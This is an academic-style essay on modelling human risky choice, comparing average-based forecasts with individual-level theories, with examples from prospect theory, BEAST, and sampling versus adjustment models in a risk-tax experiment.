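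### Typical parameters and typical people

A theory with adjustable parameters can be true of everyone even if its best-known features are not. Regenwetter and colleagues invented seven people who all follow cumulative prospect theory and whose median parameters match those that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. The median person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but three of the seven weigh losses less heavily than gains, and two weigh them more than 9 times as heavily. Each of the seven lacks at least one feature that textbooks attribute to people in general. The example shows only what the medians allow, and the members of real groups may be much more alike.

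Regenwetter and colleagues also found a median that CPT can't produce. Participants in a 1992 study named the amount x that would make an even chance of $20 or x as good as an even chance of $50 or $120. If people compared only the averages, x would be 150, and the curves that CPT usually assumes can only raise it. The median answer was 149, so at least half the participants violated this version of the theory. But a little imprecision in the answers could explain a difference of one dollar.

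### When the average is enough

Governments and companies often need to know only how many people will do something. In an experiment on taxing risky behaviour, two theories about individuals led to nearly the same forecast of the total. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) reanalysed the data from the 246 participants, who chose repeatedly between options A, B and C. Participants were given no description of the payoffs, but after each choice they saw what all three options had paid.

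In one group, the safe option always gave 0.6 points. A moderately risky option gave 2 points minus a tax, with a 3% chance of an accident that subtracted 20 points. A very risky option gave 1.5 points untaxed, with a 6% chance of the same accident. When the tax rose from 0.4 to 0.8 points, many people switched to the very risky option, and accidents rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of choices.

One explanation is that people remember a few past outcomes at random and pick the option with the best average among them. A few memories will often contain no accident. Another is that people keep a running value Q for each option and update it after every payoff R:

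new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × R.

If α is close to 1, only the latest payoff matters, and people soon forget an accident. The sampling model predicted that accidents would rise from 2.6% to 3.9%, and the adjustment model predicted a rise from 2.8% to 3.8%. Someone who only had to choose between these two taxes would not need to know which model was right.

Predicting the average response is not enough when a policy targets people by their earlier choices. Suppose 60% of people accept an offer and the organiser considers sending a second letter to those who declined. If everyone accepts with probability 0.6 each time, 60% of those who declined will accept the second offer, but if the same 40% always decline, none will. Both cases produce the same acceptance rate for the first offer, so a model that predicts only that rate, even perfectly, can't help the organiser decide whether to send the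 letter.

### Models that include differences between people

Another reply is that a model of the average may already describe a whole population. BEAST, for example, specifies how its parameters vary from person to person. In another commentary, Ido Erev and Paul Feigin suggest that fitting the distribution of people first does better in prediction contests than fitting each person first.

Specifying a distribution makes the assumptions about individuals explicit, but a good forecast of the average does not confirm them. In the earlier example of a gamble that wins or loses 50 shekels, BEAST predicts that people who imagine only one outcome will accept 41.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that β, the trait that controls biased sampling, varies from person to person between 0 and 2.6. If everyone had a β of 1.03 instead, the forecast would be the same.

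The distribution can also be right without helping to predict individuals. Over BEAST's full range of β, the chance that such a person accepts varies only from 50% to 38%. Knowing β exactly would reduce the average baseline's error by about 0.4%. BEAST's assumptions about individuals need separate tests. The model has already failed one, because real participants repeated their choices far more often than it predicted.

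### What poor individual forecasts can show

Every entry in 2018 failed to beat the average baseline, but this does not refute any theory of choice, because noise limits how well even a true theory can predict a person. Researchers need to measure that noise before using it to explain the failure. If people give nearly all the same answers when asked again, and a theory still cannot predict how they differ from one another, the theory is missing something about them.

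The success of the average baseline is not evidence that people resemble the average, because a contest that uses squared error can favour a forecast that describes nobody. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a die, whose average roll is 3.5, a number that never comes up. They rightly call this a misleading description of a die. Yet 3.5 is the forecast with the lowest expected MSE, 2.92, compared with 3.17 for a forecast of 3 or 4. If the score were the number of exact hits, 3.5 would always score zero.

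### Whether prediction or explanation should judge a theory

These arguments belong to a wider dispute about what makes a good theory. In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Yarkoni and Westfall argued that psychologists had concentrated on explaining the causes of behaviour and produced elaborate theories that predicted it poorly. They expected that more attention to prediction would improve understanding in the long run. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), Hofman and colleagues wanted researchers to combine explanation and prediction, for example by testing whether a causal explanation predicts what happens when conditions change.

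When Erev and colleagues introduced BEAST, they gave a practical reason for favouring prediction. Researchers had explained the classic anomalies with separate models that often make opposite predictions, so the models give no clear forecast when a new problem involves several anomalies at once. In a prediction contest, theorists have to specify how the effects combine.

Hertwig and Pleskac (2018) argue in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap* that science can't do without simplifications and even false generalisations. Regenwetter and Robinson replied in *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019) that this barely addressed their main point, which was about faulty logic. They are right that a simple model's usefulness does not make a conclusion about individuals valid. But their objection does not apply to researchers who claim only to forecast averages.

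Turning a good forecast into an explanation can also be computationally hard. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, consider people who choose a car with a checklist. The checklist contains the features that matter, all weighted equally, and a person accepts any car that has enough of them. A computer can efficiently find a weighted score that predicts these choices, but finding a checklist that fits them may be intractable when there are many features.

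This result concerns the worst case, though. With ten features there are only 1,024 possible lists, and a computer can try them all. The lottery problems in the contests also have few inputs, so this barrier may matter less for them than for more complicated decisions.

### Evidence that can separate two mechanisms

Erev, Cohen and Yakobi propose settling disputes about mechanisms by comparing predictions, including predictions for individuals. In the tax experiment, they fitted the sampling model and the adjustment model to each person's choices at one or two tax levels and predicted that person's choices at another. The sampling model did better for 157 of the 246 people. Its log loss, the score used for Centaur, comes to about 0.90 per choice, compared with 1.01 for the adjustment model and 1.10 for guessing among three options.

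The models also differ in how strongly they predict people will react to the latest payoff. Participants chose an option more often just after it had given the best payoff, typically by 16 percentage points. The sampling model predicted a similar increase, but the adjustment model predicted 41 points. This comparison is more informative than an overall score because it shows that the adjustment model overestimates how much people react to the latest payoff.

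Erev, Cohen and Yakobi acknowledge that winning this comparison does not make the sampling model true. In the conditions for which they report a repetition rate, people repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time. A rule that gives a repeat an 80% probability and each other option 10% would have a log loss of about 0.64 in those conditions. If people repeated their choices as often in the rest of the experiment, this rule would predict their choices far better than either model, although it does not explain why anyone prefers one option to another.

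Neither model includes this tendency to repeat, and leaving it out distorts the adjustment model's estimates more. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi simulated people who followed the adjustment model with only 1% random choices but repeated their last choice 90% of the time. Fitting the model to their choices gave an estimate of 70% random choices. The sampling model's estimates changed little in a similar test. Comparing the two models would therefore be fairer if both included repetition.

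People who have seen different things can also appear to think differently. Regenwetter and Robinson tested whether people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. Their analysis let each person have any combination of preferences consistent with this hypothesis. In three earlier datasets, the results were about 300, more than 100 and more than 10 times as probable under the hypothesis as under a model with no restrictions. The analysis therefore supported the group finding without assuming a typical person.

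Hertwig and Pleskac objected that this analysis used the true probabilities instead of the outcomes each person had sampled. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize has a 35% chance of never seeing the prize. A person who never saw it and rejects the gamble may seem to give the prize too little weight when they don't know about it. A researcher needs to know what each person sampled to tell the difference.

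An experiment could separate sampling from adjustment more directly by controlling what people see. Each participant would watch two long series of payoffs, with the options relabelled in between, and make one choice after each. Both series would contain the same payoffs, but an accident would come near the start of one and at the end of the other. The order should make no difference if people sample their memories at random, but if they keep a running value, they should avoid the option that produced the accident more when it was recent. Repeating this several times with each person would show whether everyone responds the same way or some people sample and others adjust.
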